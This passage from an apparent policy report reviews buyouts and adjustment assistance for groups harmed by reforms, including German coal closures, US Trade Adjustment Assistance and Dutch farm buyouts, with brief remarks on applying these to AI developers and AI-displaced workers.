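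Orden notes that the 1996 law never promised to end subsidies. One of its main supporters, Representative Pat Roberts, said that Congress itself was the farmers' long-term safety net. *If a buy out works for tobacco, why not a buyout program* summarises Orden's explanation that tobacco was different because a narrow benefit such as a quota is easier to buy out than broad support, and because growers become more willing to sell as the benefit shrinks.

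Canada's buyout of wine growers left much less room for a reversal. A 1988 free trade agreement with the United States obliged Canada to remove protections for its wine. The government paid growers C$8,100 an acre to pull out low-quality vines. More than 70 per cent of vineyards in British Columbia accepted, and the area under wine grapes there fell from 3,456 acres to 1,047 in a year. That implies a cost in the province of about C$20 million. An inspector can easily check that a vine has gone, and a grower who changes his mind has to wait years for a new one to bear fruit. The remaining vineyards made better wine and became more profitable.

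### Germany's coal phase-out

Germany began paying coal plants to close after it failed to impose a levy on them. The government proposed the levy in 2015, for the oldest coal plants, but the mining union and the power companies fought it. The government instead agreed to pay about €1.6 billion to gradually close several plants that burned lignite, a soft brown coal. In 2018 it set up a commission that included industry, unions, environmental groups and people from the coal regions. The commission recommended ending coal power by 2038, and parliament passed laws to do so in 2020.

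The companies, the regions and the workers all got something:

- The two main lignite companies, RWE and LEAG, were to receive €2.6 billion and €1.75 billion. In return they dropped any legal claims over the closures.
- Owners of plants burning hard coal could bid in auctions for payments to close.
- The lignite regions and some other coal areas were to get up to €40 billion by 2038 for research institutes, railways and other investment.
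- Workers aged 58 or over who lost their jobs could receive income support for up to five years until they drew a pension, at a total cost of nearly €5 billion.

The lignite industry directly employed only about 20,000 people, so the regional money alone came to about €2 million per job. The money was meant for whole regions, so the comparison is a little unfair, but it suggests how much bargaining power they had.

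The payments to the lignite companies have attracted the most criticism, because many of their plants might have closed anyway. Suppose a plant makes a profit of €20 million a year and the law closes it in year 10. If it would otherwise have run until year 25, the owner loses 15 years of profit, or €300 million. If a rising carbon price would have made it unprofitable in year 12, the owner loses only €40 million. The company knows far more than the government about which closing date is more likely, and it has a strong incentive to claim year 25 because the later date would justify more compensation.

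The European Commission, which has to approve such subsidies, questioned in 2021 whether Germany needed to pay for profits so far in the future. In 2022 RWE agreed to leave lignite by 2030, eight years early, for the same €2.6 billion. This supports the critics, since a company that expected large profits in the 2030s would probably not have given them up without extra compensation. The Commission still approved RWE's payment in 2023. In the companies' defence, nobody could be sure in 2020 what coal would earn, and high gas prices made it very profitable for a while in 2022.

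Germany's auctions produced much lower prices than its negotiations with lignite companies. In the first auction, held in 2020, the government was willing to pay up to €165,000 for each megawatt of capacity, but owners competed and the average winning bid was about €66,000. The lignite companies negotiated more than €200,000 a megawatt, although their payments also covered some costs of closing mines. Vattenfall was among the winning bidders with its huge Moorburg plant in Hamburg, and evidently didn't expect much from the plant even though it was only about five years old.

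The auctions also put pressure on owners who held out. The maximum price fell over time, and any plants left at the end faced closure without compensation. Just and colleagues recommend a similar threat, in which the government makes every group an offer and any group that refuses risks getting nothing if the reform passes without it. The threat works only if the government doesn't need every group's agreement. It could proceed without the owners of individual hard-coal plants, but hardly without RWE.

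Another way to avoid overpaying, suggested by Just and colleagues, is to set the payment after the uncertain event, for example by giving farmers more if prices turn out low. Germany adopted a version of this for LEAG in 2024. About €1.2 billion would cover restoring land and supporting workers, and the company would get up to €550 million more only if its plants would still have been profitable.

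### How compensated regions vote

The best evidence on votes comes from Spain. In October 2018 its new Socialist government agreed with unions and mining companies to close 28 coal mines by the end of 2019. *How to Get Coal Country to Vote for Climate Policy* (Bolet, Green and González-Eguino, 2023) sets out the terms. Miners could retire early if they were over 48 or had 25 years' service. Younger miners received €10,000, plus 35 days' pay for each year worked, and access to retraining. The package, including investment in the mining areas, came to €250 million over about eight years. Some 1,677 miners and contractors were going to lose their jobs, so the package came to about €149,000 per worker.

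Bolet and colleagues compared 108 mining municipalities with 416 others in the same three provinces. Socialist support had moved in parallel in the two groups from 2008 to 2016. In the election of April 2019, it rose by 1.8 percentage points more in the mining municipalities. The estimate is quite uncertain, with a plausible range of roughly 0.5 to 3 points, but even no change would have been a good result for a party closing the main local industry. Earlier research found that when a Spanish town lost jobs to offshoring, the governing party's vote fell by 1.6 points.

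The gain was no larger in places with more miners, so the payments to individuals probably do not explain it. It was larger in Asturias, where more miners belonged to unions, than in León and Teruel. Bolet and colleagues think that the unions, which held local meetings to explain the agreement, persuaded people beyond their members. Interviews support this, but the regional comparison is weak evidence because Asturias differs from the other two in many other ways.

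The election came six months after the agreement, when almost none of the investment had arrived, so the result shows how people reacted to the promise of it. Spanish coal mining was also in terminal decline. EU rules allowed subsidies to unprofitable mines only if the mines closed by the end of 2018, which let the government present itself as the miners' ally.

Germany's experience was less encouraging. Alternative für Deutschland opposed the coal phase-out and came first in much of Lusatia, LEAG's home region, in the state elections of September 2019 and the federal election of 2025. The party is strong throughout eastern Germany, so its success there does not show that the compensation backfired, but the €40 billion clearly didn't make the region's voters grateful.

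### Paying slave owners

Britain's payment of £20 million to slave owners under the Slavery Abolition Act of 1833 is the hardest case for the view that a government should pay whoever can block a reform. As a buyout, it was efficient. Colonial registers showed who claimed to own whom, and commissioners set rates according to the colony and the kind of work each enslaved person did. The government first offered the owners a loan of £15 million, and they bargained it up to a grant of £20 million. The government paid them within a few years, largely with borrowed money, and slavery did not return to the colonies.

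The enslaved people received nothing and even bore part of the cost of compensating their former owners, because as apprentices they had to keep working for them, mostly without pay. After protests in Britain and the Caribbean, apprenticeship ended for everyone in 1838, two years early for most apprentices, and the owners got no extra money. The owners kept the cash they already had but lost the remaining labour, because that concession depended on later governments.

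The argument for paying is that delay would have been worse, because each further year of slavery would have done terrible harm to the roughly 800,000 people enslaved. In 1862 Abraham Lincoln offered federal money to the slave states that had stayed in the Union if they would abolish slavery gradually. They refused, and the United States ended slavery after a war that killed more than 600,000 people. The offer came too late to prevent the war, but the states' refusal shows that a reasonable price does not guarantee a deal.

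This argument justifies only the smallest payment that would have secured the votes. Parliament may well have paid more than that, since the Reform Act of 1832 had weakened the planters in the House of Commons and a large uprising in Jamaica had made slavery harder to sustain. Just and colleagues note that powerful groups may get more in compensation than they lose from a reform. The argument also doesn't justify denying compensation to the enslaved.

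### Which buyouts last

A common view is that buyouts work when the recipients are few and easy to identify, the reform happens only once, and nobody can reverse the exit.

| Reform | Who received payment | What they gave up | Did the old system return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US crops, 1996 | Growers of several major crops | Subsidies tied to prices | Largely, by 2002 |
| US tobacco, 2004 | About 415,000 quota owners and growers | Quota and guaranteed prices | No |
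| Canadian wine, after 1988 | Most vineyards in British Columbia | Vines | No |
| German hard coal, from 2020 | Owners of the plants that won auctions | The right to sell power from coal | Briefly, for some plants in the 2022 gas crisis |
| British slavery, 1833 | Slave owners, through more than 40,000 awards | Legal ownership of people | No |

The number of recipients seems to matter little, since the tobacco buyout paid more people than live in many cities. Having a reliable list of them matters more. How hard the exit is to reverse explains the results better. Legislators can't restore an uprooted vineyard by voting, but Congress could restore crop subsidies with a single vote, and farmers still had the land and the political influence to ask for them.

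Compensating one industry can lead others to demand the same, especially if similar reforms may follow. Arel-Bundock and Pelc give the example of two chemicals, formaldehyde and hydroquinone, that US regulators might classify as causes of cancer. If the government pays the makers of one to accept regulation, the makers of the other will hold out for payment too. Paying to end a tobacco quota that dates from the 1930s sets much less of a precedent.

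Another possible explanation is that the industries were already in decline. Tobacco quotas had halved, Spanish mines depended on subsidies that were about to end, and German coal faced a rising carbon price. Bolet and colleagues also expect such agreements to be easier when an industry is weak. If so, buyouts succeed most easily where the government needs them least and is most likely to pay for losses that would have happened anyway.

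The leading AI developers are few and easy to identify, but they are growing fast, so they would demand a high price for a buyout. Rules on AI will also keep changing as models do, and a developer paid to accept one rule would have reason to resist the next. A company paid to stop training a certain kind of model would still have its staff and chips, so it could start again. A buyout would make more sense for a specific facility that inspectors can watch being shut down. It does not suit workers who lose their jobs to AI, because they hold no licence that a government could buy back and can rarely block the technology.

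## Assistance for workers displaced by trade

Governments usually offer adjustment assistance to workers who lose their jobs because of a reform. The longest-running test of this approach is Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a US programme begun in 1962 that paid for retraining and living costs when people lost their jobs to imports. Several proposals would copy TAA for workers displaced by AI, but the workers TAA helped had been harmed by a policy, the lowering of tariffs, which their unions could make harder to pass.

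The idea of assisting workers displaced by trade dates to 1945, and David McDonald, the president of the steelworkers' union, made the first major proposal in 1954, to a presidential commission on trade. The commission rejected it by 16 votes to 1. John F. Kennedy took it up, first as a senator and then as president. According to Aho and Bayard's *Costs and Benefits of Trade Adjustment Assistance* (1984), Congress created the programme in 1962 as part of a package to secure labour's support for a round of tariff cuts.

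For the first six years, the workers got nothing in return. Officials received 26 applications and approved none of them (Leibenluft 2026, *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*). Congress had tightened the wording of the law during negotiations, the tariff commission read it even more strictly, and the White House seems to have lost interest. The first approvals came in November 1969, and by the 1970s union members were calling the programme "burial insurance". This is a clear case of time inconsistency, since the government had little reason to keep its promise once it had the unions' support.

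Workers got more help when Congress wanted to pass another trade law. The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Firms* (2025) notes that Congress historically renewed and expanded the assistance together with laws that reduced tariffs. For example, a 1974 law loosened the eligibility test and gave the president new powers to negotiate trade deals. Officials approved 1.3 million workers for assistance between 1975 and 1981. But the approval rate fell from 81 per cent in 1980 to below 15 per cent in the next two years, under President Reagan.

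### From petition to benefit

The application process began with a petition to the Labor Department on behalf of everyone who had lost a job at a particular workplace. A group of at least three workers, their employer, their union or a state agency could file it. Hyman (2018) found in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* that groups of workers filed 38 per cent of petitions between 1974 and 2016, companies 36 per cent, and unions and state career centres 13 per cent each.

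The department then gave the case to one of its 20 to 30 investigators, who had to find out why the jobs had gone. The investigator contacted the company, the union and the company's customers, and could issue a subpoena for confidential sales figures. Under the rules in force from 2002, the workers qualified if the investigator found any of the following:

- imports had reduced the company's sales
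- the company had moved production abroad
- the company supplied, or bought from, another firm that met one of the first two tests

These tests left much to the investigator's judgement, because a factory may lose customers to imports in the same year that it installs new machines and a recession cuts demand. Until 2009 the programme also excluded most service workers, such as computer programmers.

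The law gave investigators 40 days to decide a case. The average time fell from 107 days in 2002 to 38 in 2003, but had risen to 153 by 2009, according to *Bureaucratic Constraints on Supporting International Integration* (Balcazar and Lee, 2025). The delays were partly due to understaffing and weak oversight. Investigators also had to collect all the evidence themselves, so one slow reply from a customer could hold up a case.

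If the investigator approved the petition, it covered everyone who lost a job at that workplace from a year before the filing until two years after the decision. Petitions between 1974 and 2016 covered about 8.2 million workers, and officials approved about 63 per cent of them.

Each worker then had to apply for the benefits, usually through a state career centre. The programme paid for training and extended unemployment benefit, in most cases only for people in training. Under the latest rules a worker could draw income support for up to 130 weeks, compared with the usual 26. Between 2001 and 2016 the median recipient got $7,500 a year for training and $15,000 a year to live on. The programme also offered a tax credit for health insurance. Workers aged 50 or over could skip the training and take wage insurance, which topped up their pay if their new job paid less than their old one.

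Workers chose their own courses, some of which were unpromising. Many trained as office clerks, computer operators or medical assistants. But people who had lost jobs making men's clothing often trained as sewing machine operators, which prepared them to return to an industry that was losing business to imports.

Hyman cites an estimate that only 25 to 45 per cent of eligible workers used the benefits. Many people who lost their jobs to imports never became eligible, because nobody filed a petition for them. Competition from China eliminated as many as 2 million US jobs in the early to mid-2000s. Leibenluft compares this loss with the roughly 130,000 workers a year whom the programme covered between 2004 and 2006. Fewer than 50,000 of them a year began training.

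Politicians influenced who applied for assistance. In *How Are Workers Compensated Following Trade Liberalization?*, Kim and Pelc mapped 36,646 petitions from 1990 to 2007 and measured legislators' attitudes from their votes and speeches about the programme. Among areas that faced the same competition from China, those whose representatives disparaged the programme produced fewer petitions, even compared with areas represented by the same party. The difference was largest for petitions from workers, who were less likely than a union or a company to know about the programme already. Where representatives disparaged the programme, more people seem to have claimed disability benefits, which most recipients keep for life.

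Kim and Pelc also think critics have underrated the programme. An influential earlier study estimated that each additional $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker raised TAA spending by 23 cents per resident and disability payments by $8. It had no local figures for TAA, so it assumed the money was spread like unemployment benefit. Kim and Pelc used the actual location of petitions and got a response 1.7 to 3.3 times as large. Even the top of that range is about 76 cents, less than a tenth of the increase in disability payments.

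### Closed to new workers since 2022

The 2015 law that last renewed the programme also set its end date. Eligibility narrowed in July 2021, and since 1 July 2022 the Labor Department has had no authority to approve new groups of workers. The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* describes how Congress let a similar provision take effect in January 2014, then restored the programme in June 2015. Congress has not restored it this time. Leibenluft blames the parties' new disagreements over trade. Congress has no need to buy support for trade agreements if it no longer wants to pass them.

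The programme is still closed. Under its current notice, the U.S. Department of Labor will make no decisions "until further notice", and it shut down its online petition system in May 2025. People have kept applying, and the department's *TAA Termination Fact Sheet* (2025) lists 1,147 petitions, covering an estimated 192,296 workers, that officials may not investigate. The Trump administration has proposed ending what remains of the programme. Representative Linda Sánchez's bill, the *TAA Modernization Act* (2026), would revive it, allow a single worker to file a petition and repeal the provision that narrowed eligibility.

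Approved workers who had lost their jobs by 30 June 2022 could keep their benefits. Thousands of others who had approval but were still working on that date lost their eligibility, including about 1,925 at Electrolux in Tennessee and 1,400 at Fiat Chrysler in Illinois. So approving workers before they are laid off, which would have helped Alberta's coal workers, is not enough unless the law also protects that approval when the programme ends.

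### Retraining and earnings

For decades most evaluations found that the programme did little to raise workers' earnings. The best-known, which the research firm Mathematica published in 2012, compared participants with similar people who had claimed only unemployment benefit. After four years the participants had almost caught up with the comparison group in employment and earnings, but they had lost a lot of income while they trained. Mathematica put the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant.

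That figure may be much too pessimistic. Many participants finished their training during the Great Recession, when few employers were hiring, while some of the comparison group had found work before it began. Four years is also a short time to recover the cost of two years' training. And workers who chose to retrain may have had worse prospects to begin with, in ways the data do not show.

Hyman got around the last problem by using differences between investigators. Supervisors assigned cases mainly according to workload and experience with an industry, and some investigators approved many more petitions than others. Suppose one approves 70 per cent of cases and another 50 per cent, and it is a matter of luck who gets which case. If the workers whose cases went to the lenient investigator later earn $10,000 more on average, the extra approvals are the likely reason. Only 20 in every 100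 of those workers owe their approval to the investigator's leniency, so each extra approval is worth

$10,000 / 0.20 = $50,000.

Hyman applied this method to about 300,000 workers who had lost their jobs, following them through Census Bureau records. Workers in the programme gave up about $10,000 in income while they trained, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers outside it. About a third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from more time in work. In areas with high unemployment, approval made workers about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another local labour market and 28 points more likely to change industry.

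The gain faded, and by the tenth year the two groups earned the same amount annually. This fading occurred only in states with short training courses, so Hyman suspects that these courses taught skills that soon went out of date.

Hyman's result deserves more weight than Mathematica's because it does not depend on finding a comparison group that resembles people who choose to retrain. It also covers a longer period. But it applies best to borderline cases, where the choice of investigator could change the decision. His data came from 24 states and Washington, D.C., and left out Michigan and Ohio. The $50,000 gain does not make the programme a bargain, since Hyman estimates an annual return of between 0 and 9.1 per cent after counting the cost of training, benefits and lost earnings. He regards this as a lower bound, partly because many approved workers never used the benefits.

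### Wage insurance

Wage insurance paid half the difference between a worker's old and new wages for up to two years, with a maximum of $10,000. Someone who had earned $50,000 and took a job at $40,000 would get $5,000 a year. Unlike unemployment benefits, wage insurance rewarded a quick return to work, because workers received nothing until they found a job.

*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) studied 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms. It compared people who were just over 50 when they lost their jobs, and so could claim wage insurance, with people just under 50, who could get only the standard training and income support. The two groups should otherwise be almost identical.

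Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which draws some people out of work. To correct for this, the study looked at workers whose petitions the department had rejected. They faced the same change in disability rules but could not get wage insurance. For example, if employment at age 50 falls by 3 percentage points among rejected workers and rises by 9 among approved ones, wage insurance accounts for a rise of 12.

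With this correction, eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years. That effect had disappeared after four years, but by then eligible workers had earned over $18,000 more in total, excluding the subsidy. This was about 26 per cent more than the $68,630 that workers just too young to qualify earned on average over the same period. The gain came mostly from finding work sooner. There was no sign that the subsidy pushed people into worse jobs, but it did not help them move into growing industries, which some supporters had hoped it would.

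Wage insurance also paid for itself, because the government spent less on the subsidies than it gained from lower unemployment benefits and higher tax receipts. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of Virginia, suggests that training may help workers' long-run earnings and employment about as much as wage insurance does, but training costs the government far more.

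The design supports a causal reading about as well as any study without random assignment could. But the evidence is strongest for people close to 50, and a 30-year-old might do better to retrain. In *Wage Insurance* (2024), a summary for the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, Hyman, Kovak and Leive add that employers might offer lower wages under a much larger scheme, knowing that the government would make up part of the difference. The rules matter too. A Canadian trial paid 75 per cent of lost wages but required workers to find a full-time job within 26 weeks. Few did, and the measured effects were modest.

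### Did the programme reduce opposition to trade?

The programme's founders also wanted it to make freer trade acceptable. Margalit's *Costly Jobs* (2011) looked for this effect in the 2004 presidential election. It used records of layoffs at individual plants to compare how George W. Bush's share of the vote had changed since 2000 in different areas. Job losses reduced his share more when they were caused by foreign competition, especially when companies had moved the work abroad. This effect was smaller where the government had approved more of the affected workers for assistance.

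Officials did not approve petitions at random, so something else about these areas may explain the difference. Margalit checked whether officials rejected more petitions from counties that already leaned towards the Democrats, and found that they did not. But an area with a good approval record might have had a stronger union or a more helpful state government, either of which could affect how people vote.

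In *The Politics of Trade Adjustment Versus Trade Protection*, Kim and Pelc mapped 25 years of industries' requests for protection, such as extra duties on imports that companies considered unfairly cheap. Counties with a history of successful TAA petitions made fewer of these requests than other counties that had faced similar competition. The pattern held within the steel industry alone. Rejected petitions had no such effect, which makes it less likely that the counties that filed petitions were just different from the rest.

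They also found that successful petitions brought Democratic candidates more votes. Their research on take-up is a reason for caution, because if people file more petitions where politicians speak well of the programme, some of those places may have been friendlier to Democrats from the start.

The same doubt applies to *Trump and trade* (2021), a study of the 2016 election by Melinda Ritchie and Hye Young You. Donald Trump, who campaigned against trade agreements, did slightly worse in counties where officials had approved a higher share of petitions for assistance, in both the Republican primary and the general election. This pattern is consistent with assistance reducing the appeal of protectionism, but does not prove that it did.

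Lake and Millimet (2015), in *An Empirical Analysis of Trade-Related Redistribution and the Political Viability*, analysed more than 4,600 votes by members of the House of Representatives on 11 free trade agreements, all of which passed. For each district, they estimated how much help workers could expect if trade cost them their jobs. The estimate combined how often officials had approved petitions from the district's main industries with how generous the state's unemployment benefit was.

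A typical increase in expected help (one standard deviation) made a representative 1.8 percentage points more likely to vote for an agreement. With around 420 members voting each time, that is seven or eight votes. Expected help could have decided only two of the 11 agreements. The agreement with Central America passed by 217 votes to 215 in 2005, and Lake and Millimet calculate that it would have failed if expected help had been 0.13 standard deviations lower. The agreement with Oman would have failed if expected help had been 0.79 standard deviations lower. The other nine would have passed with no assistance.

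The effect was larger for representatives whose districts were poorer or stood to lose more tariff protection, and for those who had won their last election narrowly. These members had the most to fear from voting for free trade, which makes the result more believable. Lake and Millimet also allowed for lasting differences between representatives and for the influence of lobbying, so their evidence is somewhat stronger than a comparison of counties. If the programme helped to pass trade agreements, its benefits may exceed its costs. Mathematica's estimate left out any benefit from such agreements, and the evaluators thought that even a modest contribution to passing them would outweigh the loss.

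### When assistance made things worse

Compensation can also alarm people who had not been worried. Kim and Gulotty (2024) call this the consternation effect in *Electoral Rewards and Punishments for Trade Compensation*. When the government announces that workers at a local factory qualify for trade assistance, it gives those workers money, but it also tells everyone else that the town lost jobs to imports.

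Kim and Gulotty studied the years from 1990 to 2007, when imports from China were growing quickly. To separate the effect of assistance from that of the layoffs, they used differences in access that came from how officials ran the programme rather than from local conditions. Assistance hurt incumbents in areas that trade had barely touched, where the announcement was most likely to be news. They suggest that governments often spend so little on compensation because politicians expect to lose votes by helping.

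Balcazar and Lee found that slow decisions also did political damage. They used 56,777 petitions from 1991 to 2019 to estimate how slow each of 192 investigators tended to be, after allowing for the industry, the state, the year and the investigator's workload. Local conditions did not determine who got a case, so some counties got slow investigators by chance. Balcazar and Lee then compared the 2016 election with those of 2008 and 2012.

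In the quarter of counties with the strongest unions, an extra delay of about 100 days raised Trump's vote share by roughly 3 percentage points. The effect was about the same whether the investigator eventually approved or rejected the petition. Balcazar and Lee think unions mattered because members tell each other how their applications are going. Surveys support this, since delays made union members 4.4 points more likely to disapprove of the president but had no clear effect on other people's opinion of him.

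The near-random assignment makes it likely that delays reduced the governing party's vote. The size of the effect is harder to believe, since most voters even in these counties had no contact with the programme. It is also unclear whether delays turned people against trade itself. Union members became less supportive of "internationalism", but the questions used to measure this were about sending American troops abroad. In a smaller survey with questions about imports and outsourcing, delays had no statistically significant effect.

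### How these findings fit together

Assistance helps people who have lost their jobs, but it also spreads the news that trade was responsible. Suppose each worker who gets help saves the incumbent one vote, and one in every hundred people who learn the cause for the first time turns against the incumbent. In a town where 1,000 workers get help and everybody already knows why the factory closed, the incumbent gains 1,000 votes. If instead 20 workers get help and 10,000 people learn the cause for the first time, the incumbent gains 20 votes and loses 100.

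So Margalit's findings and those of Kim and Gulotty can both be right. Margalit measured whether assistance softened the reaction to trade-related layoffs, which is strongest where there are many layoffs, while Kim and Gulotty found harm in places with few. The finding on delay is also compatible with the finding that Trump did worse where officials approved more petitions, because petitioners in a county with a high approval rate can still wait a year for each decision.

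Lake and Millimet's result could hold even if voters did not notice the programme. Representatives vote on a trade agreement before the layoffs happen, and may find it easier to vote yes if they can point to some help for displaced workers, even if that help later arrives slowly or reaches few people.

*Free Trade Attitudes and the Vote* (Hertling and Bisbee, 2023) uses a survey that recorded the trade views of the same 5,900 American adults in 2011, 2016 and 2020. People exposed to more trade-related layoffs became more protectionist, but this had little or no connection with how they voted for president, even in 2016. Most of the other research compares counties, and county totals cannot show which people changed their votes or why.

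One explanation is that assistance affects votes mainly through people's opinion of the government. Workers who wait five months for a decision may blame the president without changing their view of tariffs. In Balcazar and Lee's surveys, delay reduced union members' approval of the president and their trust in government but did not clearly change their views on trade, which fits this explanation well.

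The evidence for the programme's political benefits is weaker than the evidence for its political harms. Kim and Gulotty, and separately Balcazar and Lee, used chance differences in how the programme was administered to isolate its effects, and both pairs found ways in which it lost votes for incumbents. The studies that found less backlash mostly compare places where the backlash may have differed for other reasons. The benefits may still be real, particularly in hard-hit areas, but a government should not count on them if its programme is slow or reaches few of the people it promised to help.

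In 1973 President Nixon proposed replacing the programme with more generous unemployment benefits for everyone, which would avoid both problems. Nobody would have to investigate why a factory closed, so workers would get their money sooner, and the payments would not draw attention to trade as the cause of the job losses. But members of Congress voting on a trade agreement could no longer point to a programme for the workers it would hurt, and agreements with as little support as the one that passed narrowly in 2005 might then fail.

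## What voters will pay for and what workers will accept

A government that wants to buy acceptance for a reform needs voters who are willing to pay and losers who are willing to take the money. In surveys, most Americans say they would pay, or would take the money if they were the losers, but they care a great deal about who pays and who receives. Dutch farmers and American dockworkers have faced real offers of this kind, and their choices show how reliable the surveys are.

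### Whom voters want to pay

Arel-Bundock and Pelc ran three online surveys, each with 2,000 American adults. In one survey, people read about three deals. The first would spend $80 billion compensating the coal industry or its workers for closing coal power stations that cause $309 billion of illness a year. The second would spend $10 billion compensating tax-software companies or their workers for automatic tax returns that would save $2 billion a year. The third would let a foreign dictator retire safely to Switzerland in return for ending a civil war.

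Among people who took a side, 61 per cent supported the coal deal and just over half supported each of the others. By the survey's figures, the coal deal would pay for itself in about three months and the tax deal in five years. Support for the two differed by only about ten points, so people probably weren't judging the deals mainly as investments.

Support for the coal deal was about 0.7 points higher on a 0–10 scale if the money went to workers instead of companies. The two versions also differed in who had lobbied to keep the plants open, so support was higher among people who read about paying workers even though they had just read that those workers were blocking the reform. One respondent wanted to give workers a year's support and retraining but thought that "CEO's deserve nothing".

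Another of the surveys asked people to rank five objections to a buyout. The top objection for coal was that industries that harm society do not deserve taxpayers' money, while for tax software it was that industries that block good reforms do not deserve it. The worry that other industries would hold out for payment too ranked second for coal and third for tax software. Arel-Bundock and Pelc call the main objection "moral aversion". They also found that people who supported one deal tended to support the others, including the amnesty, which would cost taxpayers nothing. This pattern fits moral aversion, although some people may simply give high scores to everything.

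Respondents then imagined that the coal industry had agreed to close its plants in return for payments over five years, but that a new government stopped paying after two years because it thought the industry did not deserve any more. Of those who took a side, 43 per cent approved of stopping the payments, compared with 50 per cent for tax software. People who wanted to end coal power were more likely to approve, though the link was weak, and for tax software it was not statistically significant.

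A company should therefore be wary of payments spread over many years. If it is offered 20 a year for five years and thinks there is an even chance that the payments will stop after the second, the offer is worth 70 to it, not 100. Paying up front removes this risk, but voters can easily notice and resent one large payment to an unpopular company.

Arel-Bundock and Pelc recommend paying workers rather than the companies that employ them. That makes a deal more popular with voters, but it does not compensate the owners, who may be blocking the reform. A government could make part of what it pays a company depend on what the company does for its staff, which might satisfy both voters and owners. Without such a condition, paying an AI developer to accept a safety law would probably draw both of the top objections, at least from voters who think AI is harmful.

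Workers who lose their jobs to AI have not blocked anything, so they should attract more sympathy. But some respondents did not think the government owed anything to people whose jobs technology had made obsolete. One asked whether anybody had compensated blacksmiths when cars replaced horses.

### When money does not change minds

Compensation may have little effect if people see an issue as a matter of values. Hankinson and de Benedictis-Kessner (2024), in *How self-interest and symbolic politics shape the effectiveness of compensation*, studied compensation offered to people living near new housing. Such offers are common in Boston, where developers signed 421 agreements with neighbourhoods between 2016 and 2021. The 35 per cent that included money provided an average of $240,000, or about $1,680 for each person living close enough to receive official notice of the project.

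In the experiment, nearly 600 Bostonians looked at pictures of new apartment blocks on real sites within about a mile of their homes. The compensation offered by the developer varied at random. Higher compensation increased support for market-rate housing but had no detectable effect on support for affordable housing, even among renters. It made no difference whether the developer offered cash or spending on public amenities.

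Hankinson and de Benedictis-Kessner suggest that affordable housing makes people think about how much they sympathize with the poor, and so think less about their own finances. The theory is plausible, but the experiment is small and might have missed a modest effect. If the theory is right, money will do little to win over people who object to AI on moral or religious grounds, even if it works well on those who worry about their income.

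### Full pay for no work

Economic models usually treat work as something people put up with to get paid. On that view, everybody should accept full pay for doing nothing. Pelc (2025), in *On Paying Workers to Stop Working*, put versions of this offer to more than 7,500 Americans in three surveys. In the first, 69 per cent leaned towards leaving their job in return for a monthly cheque equal to their full salary, while a quarter leaned towards refusing. About 8 per cent were not willing at all.

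People were more willing if the money came from their former employer (7.07 on a ten-point scale) than from the government (6.39). Republicans were less willing than Democrats to join a government scheme but no less willing to stop working after a lottery win, so they seem to object more to the government's role than to not working. Protestants were more reluctant in both cases.

The second survey offered people their full salary and health insurance from a government programme. Some respondents would have to stop working, and others would only have to halve their hours. Average willingness was 6.86 for stopping and 8.17 for halving. Pelc concludes that people value their work for reasons beyond the pay, such as status and a sense of belonging. Respondents may also have preferred halving their hours because they would still have a job to fall back on if a later government cancelled the programme.

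Workers in jobs exposed to automation or offshoring were more willing to accept the money, and they identified less with their work. This held whether Pelc estimated the risk from a person's occupation or asked people how likely they thought they were to lose their job. It goes against the common idea that workers become more attached to a trade when it is threatened. Pelc suggests making an offer when workers can already see that their jobs are going, but early enough for the change to bring large benefits.

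It is less clear how well this applies to AI. Pelc estimated exposure to automation from how routine a job was, which suits industrial robots better than language models, and ran the first two surveys before ChatGPT came out. AI now threatens many well-educated professionals, a group that identified more strongly with their jobs and so might be harder to persuade. But graduates seemed more open to a government offer in the third survey, in May 2023, perhaps because they had started to see themselves as replaceable.

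### Dutch farmers who protested, applied and withdrew

In 2022 the Dutch government set out to halve emissions of nitrogen compounds by 2030, largely by paying livestock farmers to close their farms. Farmers protested across the country. Newspapers widely quoted one protester who did not want "a bag of money from the government", though Pelc points out that the speaker was a vet. In an earlier poll, 40 per cent of Dutch farmers said they would give up their business for the right compensation.

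The protests and the poll do not necessarily conflict, because farmers were also protesting against the possibility of being forced out, and a farmer can object to that and still accept a good offer. DutchNews.nl's *Voluntary farm buyouts ‘unlikely to be enough to meet nitrogen targets’* (2022) reported that compulsory buyouts had become more likely after the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency found the voluntary plan unrealistic.

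The offer to the "peak polluters" near protected nature was good, at up to 120 per cent of the value of the business. About 3,000 farms were eligible. DutchNews.nl (2023) described the reaction in June 2023 as lukewarm, and the minister was hoping for around 500 takers. By December, according to NL Times' *More farmers willing to be bought out under new nitrogen scheme* (2023), so many farmers were interested that the government wanted to roughly double the €1.5 billion it had set aside for this scheme and a more general one.

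Far fewer farmers will close down than applied for buyouts. The table combines application figures from DutchNews.nl's *Some 1,700 livestock farmers signed up for buyout schemes* (2024) with estimates from an official evaluation, *Doeltreffendheid en doelmatigheid van geselecteerde stikstofbronmaatregelen* (van der Werf, Splinter and colleagues, 2026).

| Scheme | Closures expected at the design stage | Applications | Closures now likely |
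|---|---|---|---|
| General, paying 100 per cent of value | 300 | 665 | 235 to 457 |
| Peak polluters, paying up to 120 per cent | 600 | 920 | 377 to 588 |
| Smaller livestock sectors | 45 | 104 | 40 to 87 |

About 31 per cent of the eligible peak polluters applied, not far below the 40 per cent in the poll, but only 13 to 20 per cent are likely to close. The two main schemes together had 960 grants still in force on 12 January 2026, according to a parliamentary paper published in Officiële Bekendmakingen.

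To find out why, van der Werf and colleagues interviewed 13 advisers who had worked with more than 300 farmers. The advisers had told hesitant farmers to sign anyway and put the first payment aside. As a result, many farmers applied only to keep the option open. Participants also had to promise never to keep the same kind of animal again anywhere, which put many off. Meanwhile, prices for milk, meat and eggs rose, and selling to another farmer became more attractive. Some farmers wanted the family business to survive, and some trusted a private buyer more than the government. Others withdrew because they were not sure the council would let them use the site for something else.

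These accounts are second-hand, but they fit Pelc's surveys quite well. Some farmers preferred a provincial scheme because it let them close only part of their business, much as Pelc's respondents preferred to halve their hours.

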